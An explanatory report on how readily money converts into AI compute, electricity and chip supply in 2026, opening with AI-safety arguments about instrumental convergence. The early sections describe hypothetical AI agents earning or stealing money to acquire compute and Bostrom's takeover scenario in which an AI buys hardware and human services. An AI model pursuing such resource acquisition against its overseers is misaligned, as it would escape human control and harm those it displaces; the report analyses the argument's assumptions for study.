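# How readily money converts into compute, energy and physical capacity today

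## What does it mean to turn money into compute, energy and physical capacity?

How readily money converts into a resource depends on how much of it a given sum buys, how soon, and how likely the buyer is to be refused. Financial assets can be exchanged for one another with almost no effort. Physical resources vary. A buyer can find a tonne of wheat on most days of the year, but a grid connection big enough for a factory may take years. The computers that train and run artificial intelligence are among the harder things to buy. They fill data centers, large buildings packed with specialised chips, and a big one needs land, cooling, staff and as much electricity as a city. The computing power that data centers supply is usually called "compute".

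How easily money converts into compute matters for a group of related arguments in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Writers in the field argue that an AI agent (a system that plans and acts on its own) would have reason to gather resources whatever its goal, because resources help with almost everything. An agent that earned or stole money could buy more computing power and use it to get more money. Buying the computing power looks like the easy step, and it usually gets the least discussion.

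### The idealised argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence. By a "drive" he means a tendency that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it, and his drives include acquiring resources and using them efficiently. In the accompanying talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and does not include money. He holds that having more of these four resources helps with almost any goal.

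Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would also help, since it could buy chess books and hire tutors. So it forms subgoals of acquiring both. When others hold the resources, Omohundro puts trade first among the ways to get them, ahead of manipulation, theft and violence. He also considers speed valuable, because a system that gets resources sooner can use them for longer and can keep others from having them.

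Exchange enters a second time through what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle. A system should divide its resources among its parts until one more unit would add the same expected utility (its own score for outcomes, weighted by their probability) wherever the unit went. If one part would gain more than another, the system does better to shift resources toward it. Omohundro is thinking of internal matters, such as how much storage to give to memories. Carried over to a market, his principle becomes the textbook rule for a consumer:

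gain from one more chip ÷ price of a chip = gain from one more unit of power ÷ price of that unit

An agent should divide its budget so that the last dollar spent on chips does as much good as the last dollar spent on electricity. It can follow this rule only while it can buy a little more of either. If no utility can deliver more power before 2030, the agent will have more chips than it can power or more cash than it can use well, and reallocating its budget won't help.

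In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, including acquiring resources. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. He notes that a resource's value depends on what available technology can do with it. With mature technology, he argues, an agent could turn basic resources such as space, matter and free energy into computers, backup systems or defences, so these resources could serve almost any goal. The agent would make what it needs directly from matter and energy, without having to buy anything.

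Bostrom also describes an exception to the argument. An agent that lacks the technology to acquire resources cheaply, or to convert generic physical resources into useful infrastructure, may often find that gathering more is not worthwhile. The same may hold for an agent competing with others of similar power. The thesis therefore already allows for something very like friction, meaning anything other than the listed price that stands between having money and having the resource. It remains open how far the exception covers agents in the world as it is.

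Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats most of this and estimates how readily funding becomes hardware. In the short term, he writes, computing power should scale roughly linearly with funding, so twice the money buys about twice the computers. Buyers who rent computers over the internet through cloud services don't even have to wait for delivery. A million dollars could expand a program that ran on a single PC by a factor of thousands, but expanding one that already needed a supercomputer would cost far more. He adds that buyers will bid up the price as digital minds take up more of the world's installed computers, and that new factories normally take several years to build. The linear estimate therefore applies to a small buyer in a large market. In the book's takeover scenario, the AI earns or steals money and uses it to buy computing power and human services, but Bostrom gives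 little attention to the obstacles to those purchases.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the argument, which shows more exactly what the argument leaves out. The paper divides a model universe into regions. At each time step, the agent assigns some of its resources to each region, and these determine what it can do there. Each action may use up resources or produce new ones, and technology is an action that replaces some resources with others. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that ties up some resources but permanently uses up none and yields something new, as solar panels replace the energy used to make them. The paper proves that every optimal strategy exploits a region if three conditions hold: the agent does not care what happens there, a cheap lunch there uses only resources that the agent's plans elsewhere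 leave free, and the proceeds are enough for a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise reach.

The proof is sound, and its authors call the theorems mathematically easy, but in the basic model the agent can assign whatever it gains in one region to any other region at the next step. The model has no prices, queues or sellers who decline, although one could add these as extra actions and conditions. The agent's utility also depends only on the final state of the universe, so a four-year delay doesn't reduce it unless the delay runs past the end of the plan.

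### Usefulness, transformation and purchase

Three different claims run through these texts:

1. Resources are useful for many goals.
2. Technology can transform one physical resource into another.
3. Money can buy resources at short notice.

Even the claim about usefulness is disputed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly selected desires would probably choose. He found a bias toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping one's present desires, but no comparable bias toward acquiring resources. His result concerns what an agent would want, and an agent that does want resources, for whatever reason, still has to get them.

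Transforming resources into compute, energy and physical capacity is a matter of physics and engineering, and it is hard to dispute that this is possible given enough time. People already make chips from sand and electricity from sunlight. But a buyer cannot infer from this when the capacity will be available. In the spring of 2020, every hospital wanted ventilators and engineers knew how to make them from steel and plastic, but governments with open budgets still could not buy enough in time.

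Money can also buy things that no physical process could make from raw materials, such as a lawyer's afternoon or the right to use a patent. Money itself transforms nothing. It persuades a current holder to give something up, or it pays someone to make more. Buying from a current holder can take minutes, but the world's total stays fixed and another user goes without. Paying someone to make more takes as long as production does. A claim that money converts "quickly" may therefore be true of existing supply but badly wrong about new production.

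The assumption that a useful resource can be readily bought is easy to miss. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the companion site of a book about superintelligence, observes that drivers have many destinations but almost all of them must stop for fuel. The comparison illustrates well how one resource can serve many goals, but it also assumes a filling station where anyone can buy fuel at a posted price within five minutes.

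An agent that made its own inputs could do without sellers, but this would be hard to achieve. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, accepts that a promising AI project would attract more effort and talent, but calls it a much more ambitious claim that one project would grow large enough to rival the rest of the world in producing what it needs. Until then, the project has to deal with the people who have the chips and power stations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a similar view from their model, in which trade is plausibly the easiest way for a machine to get resources held by humans only while it is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. There is a separate dispute about whether limits on purchase would stop a system beyond that point or only delay it. For less powerful systems, the argument depends on the claim about purchase, which can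 be tested against present-day prices, queues and statutes.

### Four measures of convertibility

If a good were perfectly convertible, any buyer could spend any sum at the listed price and receive the good immediately. Four measures capture most of the difference between real goods and this ideal. Quantity is how much of the resource the sum buys. Lead time is the time from ordering to having a working resource. Price impact is how much the buyer's own purchase raises the price. The chance of refusal is the probability that a seller, an official or anyone else with a veto turns the buyer down.

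Someone with $10,000 to invest in a large listed company can see how many shares the money will buy. During trading hours, the order goes through in under a second without visibly moving the price, and the seller neither knows nor cares who is buying. (The broker checked the buyer's identity once, when the account was opened.) Someone with $500,000 for a house can buy one, or none if nothing suitable is on the market. Searches, surveys and paperwork take weeks or months, and the owner can accept another offer or decide not to move. If the buyer wants the whole street, the last few owners can hold out for a higher price once they realize the buyer has all the other houses.

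The difference is partly one of scale. A buyer who tries to invest $10 billion in that same company will push up the price, will have to disclose the holding and may need a regulator's consent. Convertibility is therefore a property of a particular purchase by a particular buyer, and only loosely of the good itself. Price impact alone can greatly reduce how much the buyer gets. Suppose a good is listed at $2 a unit and the price climbs steadily to $3 as one buyer takes 10,000 units. The buyer pays $2.50 on average, or $25,000 in total. That money would have bought 12,500 units at the listed price, so the buyer gets a fifth less than expected.

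Buyers can often trade one measure against another, such as by paying more for faster delivery. This works only when money can remove the cause of the delay. If a project needs approval from a planning board that meets in March, a higher bid won't move the meeting to January.

### From a dollar to a running model

Someone starting from nothing needs several things before they can run an AI model on their own computers. They first need chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at the same time. A manufacturer mounts the chips, commonly eight together, in a server with memory and networking equipment. The servers need a building with cooling and backup power, and the building needs a grid connection, which means a substation, lines and an agreement with the utility. Somebody has to generate electricity for as long as the servers run. The owner also needs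 technicians to replace failed parts and engineers to keep thousands of chips working on one job.

If the buyer starts everything on the same day, the total wait is the longest of the separate lead times. Suppose, for illustration, that the servers take six months, the building eighteen and the grid connection forty-eight. The buyer can then run the model after forty-eight months. Paying double to get the servers in three months would not shorten the wait, and the servers would age in a warehouse for nearly four years. If the steps must happen one after another, their lead times add up and the wait is longer.

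Renters can skip the chain because somebody else has already completed it. They usually pay by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. The price and the number of chips a customer can get at once depend on conditions in the rental market. But renters as a group can use only the capacity that owners have already built.

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A newer chip with two and a half times the computing power of an H100 counts as 2.5. The unit is convenient, but it treats chips as interchangeable regardless of where they are. A thousand H100-equivalents spread over ten cities are much less useful for training a single large model than a thousand in one hall, because the chips must constantly exchange data.

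Electrical capacity is measured in watts, the unit for the rate at which equipment draws energy. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A megawatt-hour is the energy that a one-megawatt load uses in an hour. The table shows calculations for 1,000 H100s running at full load for a year. The allowance for cooling, the rental price and the electricity price are round assumptions.

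| Item | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the chips alone | 1,000 × 700 watts | 0.7 megawatts |
| Power for complete servers | 125 servers × 10.2 kilowatts | about 1.3 megawatts |
| Power for the site | servers plus 20% for cooling and losses | about 1.5 megawatts |
| GPU-hours in a year | 1,000 × 8,760 hours | 8.76 million |
| Yearly rental bill | 8.76 million × $3 | about $26 million |
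| Electricity within that bill | 13,140 megawatt-hours × $80 | about $1 million |

The site draws roughly as much power as 1,200 American homes use on average, and at the same ratio a gigawatt would run about 650,000 such chips. Each extra dollar in the hourly price adds $8.76 million to the yearly bill. On these assumptions, electricity makes up about 4% of what the renter pays, so doubling its price would hardly matter. But if the site could get only 0.75 of the 1.5 megawatts it needs, half of the chips would sit idle, however much money was left over.

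## How much computing power can money rent, and how fast?

Renting computing power avoids the wait for chips, a building and a grid connection, but it can still take from five minutes to most of a year. The wait depends mainly on how many chips the customer wants and whether the chips have to work together.

### Sellers and terms

Hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out AI chips alongside storage, databases and other cloud services. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda mainly rent out AI chips. Peer-to-peer marketplaces such as Vast.ai list machines owned by others, from small data centers to hobbyists with gaming cards, and take a share of the rent. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, a comparison site, covers more than 35 sellers across all three types.

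An on-demand customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time. Spot rental costs less, but the provider can take the chip back at short notice, so the customer's program has to save its progress often. A customer who reserves capacity commits for months or years, usually at a lower hourly price and with part of the money due in advance. Some clouds also sell prepaid blocks, which provide a fixed number of chips between two dates. A block suits someone who needs 200 chips for only two weeks in March.

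On-demand rental is a small part of the business, though it is the part most outsiders see. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, most rental volume goes through privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer. SemiAnalysis polls more than 100 buyers and sellers each month. It also arranges rentals and sells price data, so it knows the market from inside and benefits from interest in it. Startups and smaller AI labs mostly sign for one to three years. The large labs dominate contracts of four or five years, which often cover a whole site of 50 or 100 megawatts, or roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips. Neoclouds like these contracts because they can borrow against them to build the site.

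Waiting times also increase with the size of the order. Software assigns a single on-demand chip in minutes if one is free. Renting several hundred connected chips usually involves a salesperson, a contract and some testing, which takes days or weeks. A customer who wants a large cluster may have to wait for the owner to install it. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis heard that new clusters of Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100, would not be ready until June or July. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

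### From the 2023 shortage to the 2026 shortage

The one-year H100 contract has the clearest price history. The table's figures come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and are in dollars per GPU-hour. The ranges cover the middle half of the market by price, and the composite is a weighted average of prices from many sellers.

| Period | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
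|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | no figure | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.85–3.15 | 3.91 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 2.20–3.00 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | sold out | 2.80 |

In 2023, AI companies wanted more H100s than Nvidia could deliver, and a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour. By October 2025, the midpoint price had fallen to $1.70. Neoclouds had spare chips and cut prices to keep them in use before Blackwell arrived, and most observers expected Blackwell to push H100 rents even lower.

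Rents instead rose 38% in five months, to a midpoint of $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from freely downloadable models and from AI agents that write software, which run for hours and use a great deal of compute. Soaring memory prices had also made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or dropped their plans.

Renting compute had become harder than the price suggests. On-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip, and customers who held some would not give it up. SemiAnalysis sought 64 H100s or H200s, a modest order, and half of the providers it asked had none. Some large neoclouds no longer rented out single servers. Customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for Blackwell chips on Amazon's spot market, normally the cheap option, and a few renters sublet parts of their clusters. Expiring contracts did not free up capacity because customers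 renewed them, in some cases for four years.

Bostrom's remark that cloud renters need not wait for delivery was a fair description of the market in October 2025 but a poor one by March 2026. Within that half year, the chance that a provider would turn a customer away went from low to high, while on-demand list prices changed little. Providers tend to keep the same on-demand price for months, so when demand rises, the chips run out before the price moves.

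### The autumn peak and the November cuts

Chip rents peaked in the autumn of 2026 and then fell. Ornn, which compiles an index from completed rentals, put the H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) at $6.53 an hour on 24 November, about 16% below its high earlier that month. Rents for two Blackwell chips had also fallen, the B200's by 8.8% from its November high and the B300's by about 24% from a peak in mid-October. Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報) reported these figures in *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). Rents had climbed steeply before these falls, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on SpaceX's rents, puts B200 prices 48% above their level in late August.

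The same week, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also rents out chips in very large data centers, reportedly cut its asking price for small Blackwell clusters from $15 to $15.50 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. The new price is close to what bulk customers such as Anthropic and Google pay, so small customers had been paying about 40% more per chip. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, so SpaceX was offering them to a new tenant for early 2027 at about $5 an hour per chip, 23% below Ornn's figure.

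Both pieces of news come from a SemiAnalysis report to paying clients. As of 27 November, neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had confirmed it, and Anthropic's reasons were unknown. SpaceX had an obvious motive to cut early, because most of its leases are short and a wave of newer chips is due in 2027.

The fall was uneven. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the B200 rose to $9.52 in the week to 28 November, while the B300 fell to $10.85 and the H100 and H200 both rose. On 3 December, 24 of the 82 offers on *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index*, a comparison page that earns commission from sellers, were at least 20% below their own 90-day median. Most of the 82 were spot offers or machines on community marketplaces. Small amounts of compute had probably become easier to rent by early December, but a few weeks of mixed prices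 are too little evidence to tell whether the shortage is ending.

### Why published prices disagree

In mid-October, one index of completed neocloud rentals was $2.74 per H100-hour. The median advertised on-demand price that week was $3.53, nearly 30% higher. A million dollars rents about 42 H100s for a year at the lower price and about 32 at the higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) notes that the two figures are based on different data and periods, so they are not directly comparable.

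An advertised price is only an asking price. The median above came from 36 listings by 34 providers and gave unrented listings the same weight as popular ones. The index of completed rentals gives more weight to big deals, and big customers tend to negotiate discounts. Customers who commit for a year also generally pay less per hour than those who can leave at any time.

The middle of a price list is a better guide than its extremes. In September, GPUTable's lowest listing for an H100 was about 16 cents an hour. Electricity alone costs about 12 cents of that under the round assumptions used earlier for 1,000 H100s, so the listing cannot have been a normal commercial rate. It may have been a spot machine that its owner could take back at any moment, or an error. A budget for 1,000 chips based on that price would be too low by a factor of fifteen or more.

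Even a careful average of prices can fail to show a shortage, because it can't include the customers whom sellers turned away. SemiAnalysis's composite index slipped from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026, while its own one-year contract prices rose by more than a third and on-demand chips sold out. The composite gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces, and when a source stops reporting a price, the index carries the last one forward for a limited time. Both methods are sensible ways to keep an index steady.

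It is therefore safe to compare an index only with its own past. The one-year price rises 17% from $2.35 in March to $2.74 in October, but the two figures come from different indexes, and we can't tell how much of the rise is due to that change. The problem is larger for the H200. Ornn's price of $6.53 is more than twice the October price of an H100, although the two chips have the same processor. The H200's extra memory probably explains only part of the gap, and the rest may come from differences in which deals each index counts.

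### One GPU-hour is not like another

A customer who rents a GPU-hour also gets a particular amount of memory, a location, a level of reliability and, most importantly, a network, so GPU-hours are not a uniform good like barrels of oil. Thousands of chips in one building with fast links between them make a cluster.

In training, a slow network wastes rented time because chips wait while they exchange results. As an invented example, suppose each chip calculates for one second between exchanges. If an exchange takes 0.2 seconds in a connected cluster, the chips spend 83% of their time calculating, and at a rent of $4 an hour, each hour of actual calculation costs $4.80. If it takes four seconds over ordinary internet links, the chips spend only 20% of their time calculating, and each hour of calculation costs $10 even if they rent for $2 an hour. Researchers have developed training methods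 that exchange data less often, but slow networks still raise the cost of calculation in most large training runs. By contrast, each copy of a finished model fits on one server or one rack of servers, so an operator can run a thousand copies in a thousand places and lose very little.

Prices for the two kinds of capacity had begun to diverge by late November. Musk wrote on 28 November that deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, that tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, some of them by a lot, and that SpaceX's average rent per chip was rising. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) notes that he did not say every large deployment costs more. Musk gave no figures, and he had good reason to reassure investors after a week of headlines about price cuts. But his claim about smaller deployments fits the SemiAnalysis report,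 and the split is plausible because anyone with a few spare servers can compete for small customers, while only a handful of companies own a hall with tens of thousands of linked chips.

This means that money converts well into many small amounts of compute but less well into one large amount, even if the total number of chips is the same.

### Renting 8, 1,000 and 50,000 chips

The table compares three hypothetical customers who want to rent computing power in early December 2026. The waits are estimates, and each price comes from a different part of the market, so the rows do not show how the price per chip changes with order size.

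| Order | Price per GPU-hour | Total cost | Likely wait | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s for a month | $3.53, advertised on-demand median | about $20,000 | minutes, if a server is free | no free server |
| 1,000 connected H100s for a year | $2.74, completed neocloud rentals | about $24 million | weeks to a few months | few blocks of this size come free |
| 50,000 H200s for a year | $5, SpaceX's reported offer | about $2.2 billion | until early 2027 | one known seller, and other bidders |

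A customer who wants eight chips needs one server. With an account in good standing and a server available, the work can start within hours. If the preferred cloud has nothing free, a marketplace probably will, and a program that tolerates interruptions can use spot capacity. In March 2026, however, the same customer could have spent days contacting providers to find a server. A purchase this small doesn't affect prices.

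A customer who wants a thousand connected chips must find a provider with a block of that size coming off contract, or a new one on the way, and negotiate the price privately. SemiAnalysis puts the typical advance payment at 25%, which would be about $6 million for this order. The customer could shorten the wait by renting 100 chips from each of ten providers, which would be fine for running a finished model for the public but bad for training a new one. An order this size is well within the range that Musk described as getting cheaper.

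Offers to rent 50,000 chips at once are rare, and the one from SpaceX exists because a very large tenant was leaving. If another company takes those chips first, the customer's usual alternative is a four- or five-year contract for an unfinished site. That commits the customer to far more money, around $11 billion over five years if the price stayed at $5 per chip-hour, and exposes the order to every delay in chips, buildings and power. At 1.5 megawatts per thousand chips, the site would need about 75 megawatts. A higher bid might win the SpaceX chips, but it cannot make another 50,000 available by January.

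Bulk buyers often pay less per chip than small ones, as SpaceX's old price list shows. But they wait longer, commit for longer and have few sellers to choose from.

### Trading compute as a commodity

If compute were a standard commodity, buyers could protect themselves against some of these swings with futures, contracts that set a price now for a later date. CME Group, whose exchanges list crude oil and corn, announced two such contracts in August 2026, one for the H100 and one for the B200. Each contract represents one month's rent of a single chip (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). When it ends, the losing side pays the winning side in cash, based on a price index from the New York company Silicon Data, and no chip is delivered.

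A month has about 730 hours, so at $2.74 an hour one H100 contract would cover about $2,000 of rent. A developer who planned to rent 1,000 chips for the next year could buy 12,000 contracts. If rents then rose by a dollar an hour, the developer's bill would go up by $8.76 million, and the contracts would pay out about the same amount as long as the index rose as much as the developer's own rent. A data center owner could sell the same contracts to protect itself against a fall in rents.

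Trading was to start on 5 October. In August, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator, asked the public for views on compute contracts in general. According to its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), most prices come from private deals, they differ widely between providers, regions and contract types, and a few dominant companies may be able to influence them. The agency's preliminary view is that compute may not yet be as fungible, standardized and liquid as the goods that usually underlie futures. It received more than 100 responses, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026).

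On 21 September the agency extended its review of the CME contracts by 45 days, to 9 November, saying they raised "novel or complex" issues, according to the Chinese financial news report *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (金融界, 2026). In early November CME agreed to wait at least another 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange could list a similar contract in the meantime. Trading can therefore begin in early 2027 at the soonest (金融界, *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年*, 2026). CME had complained in August that a smaller exchange, Kalshi, was offering something similar while CME's own contracts were under review (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, 2026). The exchange company ICE and a firm called Architect also have plans, and the rivals use different price benchmarks (Chmiel, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, 2026).

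Manipulation worries the agency most, and some people in the industry share the concern. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the startup Compute Desk, told the agency that the on-demand and short-term markets are so thin that moving an index based on them would be cheap. For example, a trader with 100,000 H100 contracts could overpay by $2 an hour for 500 chips, which would cost about $730,000 over a month. If that raised the index by 20 cents, the contracts would gain about $14.6 million. Exchanges can limit how many contracts one trader holds, which would reduce the possible profit, but the underlying market would stay thin.

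Compute also cannot be stored. A copper merchant who expects a shortage next year can buy now and sell later, which ties today's price to next year's and softens the shortage. An unused GPU-hour is lost, so a glut in one month cannot relieve a shortage in the next. Electricity has nearly the same problem and still has large futures markets, so such markets do not require storage. But they developed around a uniform product delivered at named points on a grid, and GPU rental has no equivalent yet.

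Even a successful futures market would meet only part of a compute buyer's needs, because the contracts pay out in dollars. A developer who held them through a month like March 2026 would have received some compensation for the higher rent but could still have found no chips to rent.

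## What limits the number of AI chips for sale?

Renting only divides up chips that are already installed. New chips come from a short chain of factories, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, and the step with the least capacity limits how many can be sold.

### From wafer to server

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. A chip factory, or fab, builds billions of transistors on it in layers. The wafer is then cut into dies, the small rectangles that do the calculating. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the dies for the four big American designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD), as the research institute Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

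AI processors need data quickly, so each one sits beside stacks of memory dies called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large quantities. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC also does most of this packaging, using a process called CoWoS. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta fit the finished packages into servers.

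The production times in the table are rough, and the last column reflects what makers and analysts reported during 2026.

| Step | Main suppliers | Time in production | Queue in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC | 3–4 months | demand above supply, and 2027 looks tighter |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 6 months | Samsung sold out for 2027, SK hynix in effect through 2029 |
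| Advanced packaging | mainly TSMC | 1–2 months | about 10% short of demand |
| Server assembly | several contract manufacturers | a few weeks | mostly waits for chips and memory |

With no queue, a server built from scratch would take about eight or nine months, because factories can make the processor and the memory at the same time. Buyers often get one sooner because Nvidia orders wafers and memory before it has sold the chips.

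### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

In 2023 and 2024, packaging limited output. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said in September 2023 that the company could meet only about 80% of the demand for its CoWoS packaging and that the shortage might last 18 months. His estimate was about right. Epoch AI found that the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, and that the pressure eased as TSMC expanded. Some shortage remained, and TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026) cites a projection by the market research firm TrendForce that the shortfall would narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

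Memory became the tightest constraint on AI chip supply during 2025. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), about twice as much as the H200, so even making the same number of chips would have required far more memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of an AI chip's component cost in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The four designers spent about $30 billion more on components in 2025 than in 2024, and about $20 billion of that increase went to HBM.

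The shortage was worse by October 2026. SK hynix told investors on a call that customers were asking for more than twice as much as it could supply (권 and 박, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, 2026). Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027 and was still getting requests for more (권, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*, 2026).

Both companies profit when customers fear a shortage, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. The customers' behavior is better evidence. Some want to cut their HBM stacks from twelve dies to eight, which would spread a limited supply of memory over more processors (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Designers would be unlikely to accept less memory per chip if processors were scarcer than memory.

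Processor wafers may be the next limit. In 2024 and 2025, the four designers took only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafer output, and phone makers took much of the rest. When the designers needed more wafers, they could outbid other customers instead of waiting for new fabs. Outbidding others gets harder as the designers' share grows and as newer chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to TSMC's crowded 3-nanometre process. TSMC expects supply in 2027 to be tighter than in 2026, and its total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

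AI computing power has grown much faster than that because AI chip designers have taken a larger share of the wafers and each new chip is more powerful. Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom supplies, show both effects. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled (Somala and You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, 2026).

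### Who gets the chips

Memory makers have more customers than they can supply, and they ration their output partly by raising prices. In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix kept 80% of its revenue as operating profit. But memory makers also choose whom to supply and make those customers commit years ahead.

SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 large customers, including the main cloud companies. The agreements usually run for five years, keep prices within an agreed range, and require a deposit. They cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Counting orders still under negotiation, SK hynix considers its HBM and ordinary memory effectively sold out through 2029, and some customers want contracts longer than five years. Samsung has signed 10 large customers, is negotiating with 10 more, and aims to have 60–70% of its 2030 capacity under contract. Memory used to swing between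 glut and shortage. In *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*, Hsiao (2026) sees that pattern giving way, at least for now.

Some buyers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the machines. This only makes sense for a buyer that is sure it will still want the memory several years later.

Nvidia also decides who gets its chips when supply is short. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, told investors in September 2024 that he and Elon Musk, both among the richest people in the world, had taken Nvidia's chief executive to dinner and begged him to accept more of their money. TSMC has sent its own teams to check on the construction and power supply of American data centers before deciding how much capacity to add, evidently because a customer's budget is not enough to convince it that the demand is real.

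Large, established buyers do well under this system. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The market researcher IDC found that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available capacity for the two main kinds of memory, DRAM and NAND, as Gangwar reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026). Everyone else, including people buying phones, competes for the rest. IDC expects new capacity to go to AI and servers first, and forecasts about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. AI companies are therefore getting memory partly by pricing out people who can afford less. A rich newcomer could do the same with ordinary memory chips, but would find it harder with HBM, because AI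 companies already take nearly all of it and few poorer customers are left to outbid.

Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ by two years or more. IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028. Samsung expects supply to stay tight that year, and Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports the longest estimate.

### Why a newcomer cannot simply build a fab

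TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022, when it put the cost of the first two at $40 billion. It has finished the building, is installing the machines, and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of its latest plan but nearly five years after the announcement. The dates come from TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, transcribed by 张 in *台积电法说会*. Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, has taken even longer. Samsung announced it in November 2021 and was only starting to move machines in by October 2026, partly because it had slowed work while it looked for customers.

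TSMC can build much faster in Taiwan. It told investors on the same call that it would add another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with production planned for the first half of 2028. That is less than two years away, although some of the preparation may have come before the announcement. TSMC already has trained staff, local suppliers and working fabs of the same kind next door. A newcomer would have none of these, so Arizona is probably a better guide to how long it would take, though an optimistic one.

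The supply of chipmaking machines also limits chip production. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print patterns far smaller than a virus. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that do this. It builds several dozen a year, at around $200 million or more each. TSMC says that chipmaking equipment is in short supply and that it plans its needs with toolmakers well in advance. A new customer would join the queue behind TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and Intel.

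After a fab is built and equipped, engineers still have to get it making chips that work. The proportion of good dies on a wafer is called the yield, and for a new process it usually starts low and improves over months or years as engineers track down faults. If a wafer costs $20,000 to process and holds 60 large dies, each good die costs about $420 at a yield of 80% and about $1,100 at 30%. At the lower yield, the fab also produces fewer than half as many good dies. Output takes time to build up even when yields are good. TSMC, which has as much experience as any company of starting new processes, began volume production of its 2-nanometre chips in late 2025 with good yields, and three quarters later those chips brought in 8% of its wafer revenue.

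More money would not speed TSMC up much. At the end of September 2026 it held about $126 billion in cash and securities, roughly twice the $60–64 billion it plans to spend on new capacity and equipment this year. It has nearly 20 fabs under construction.

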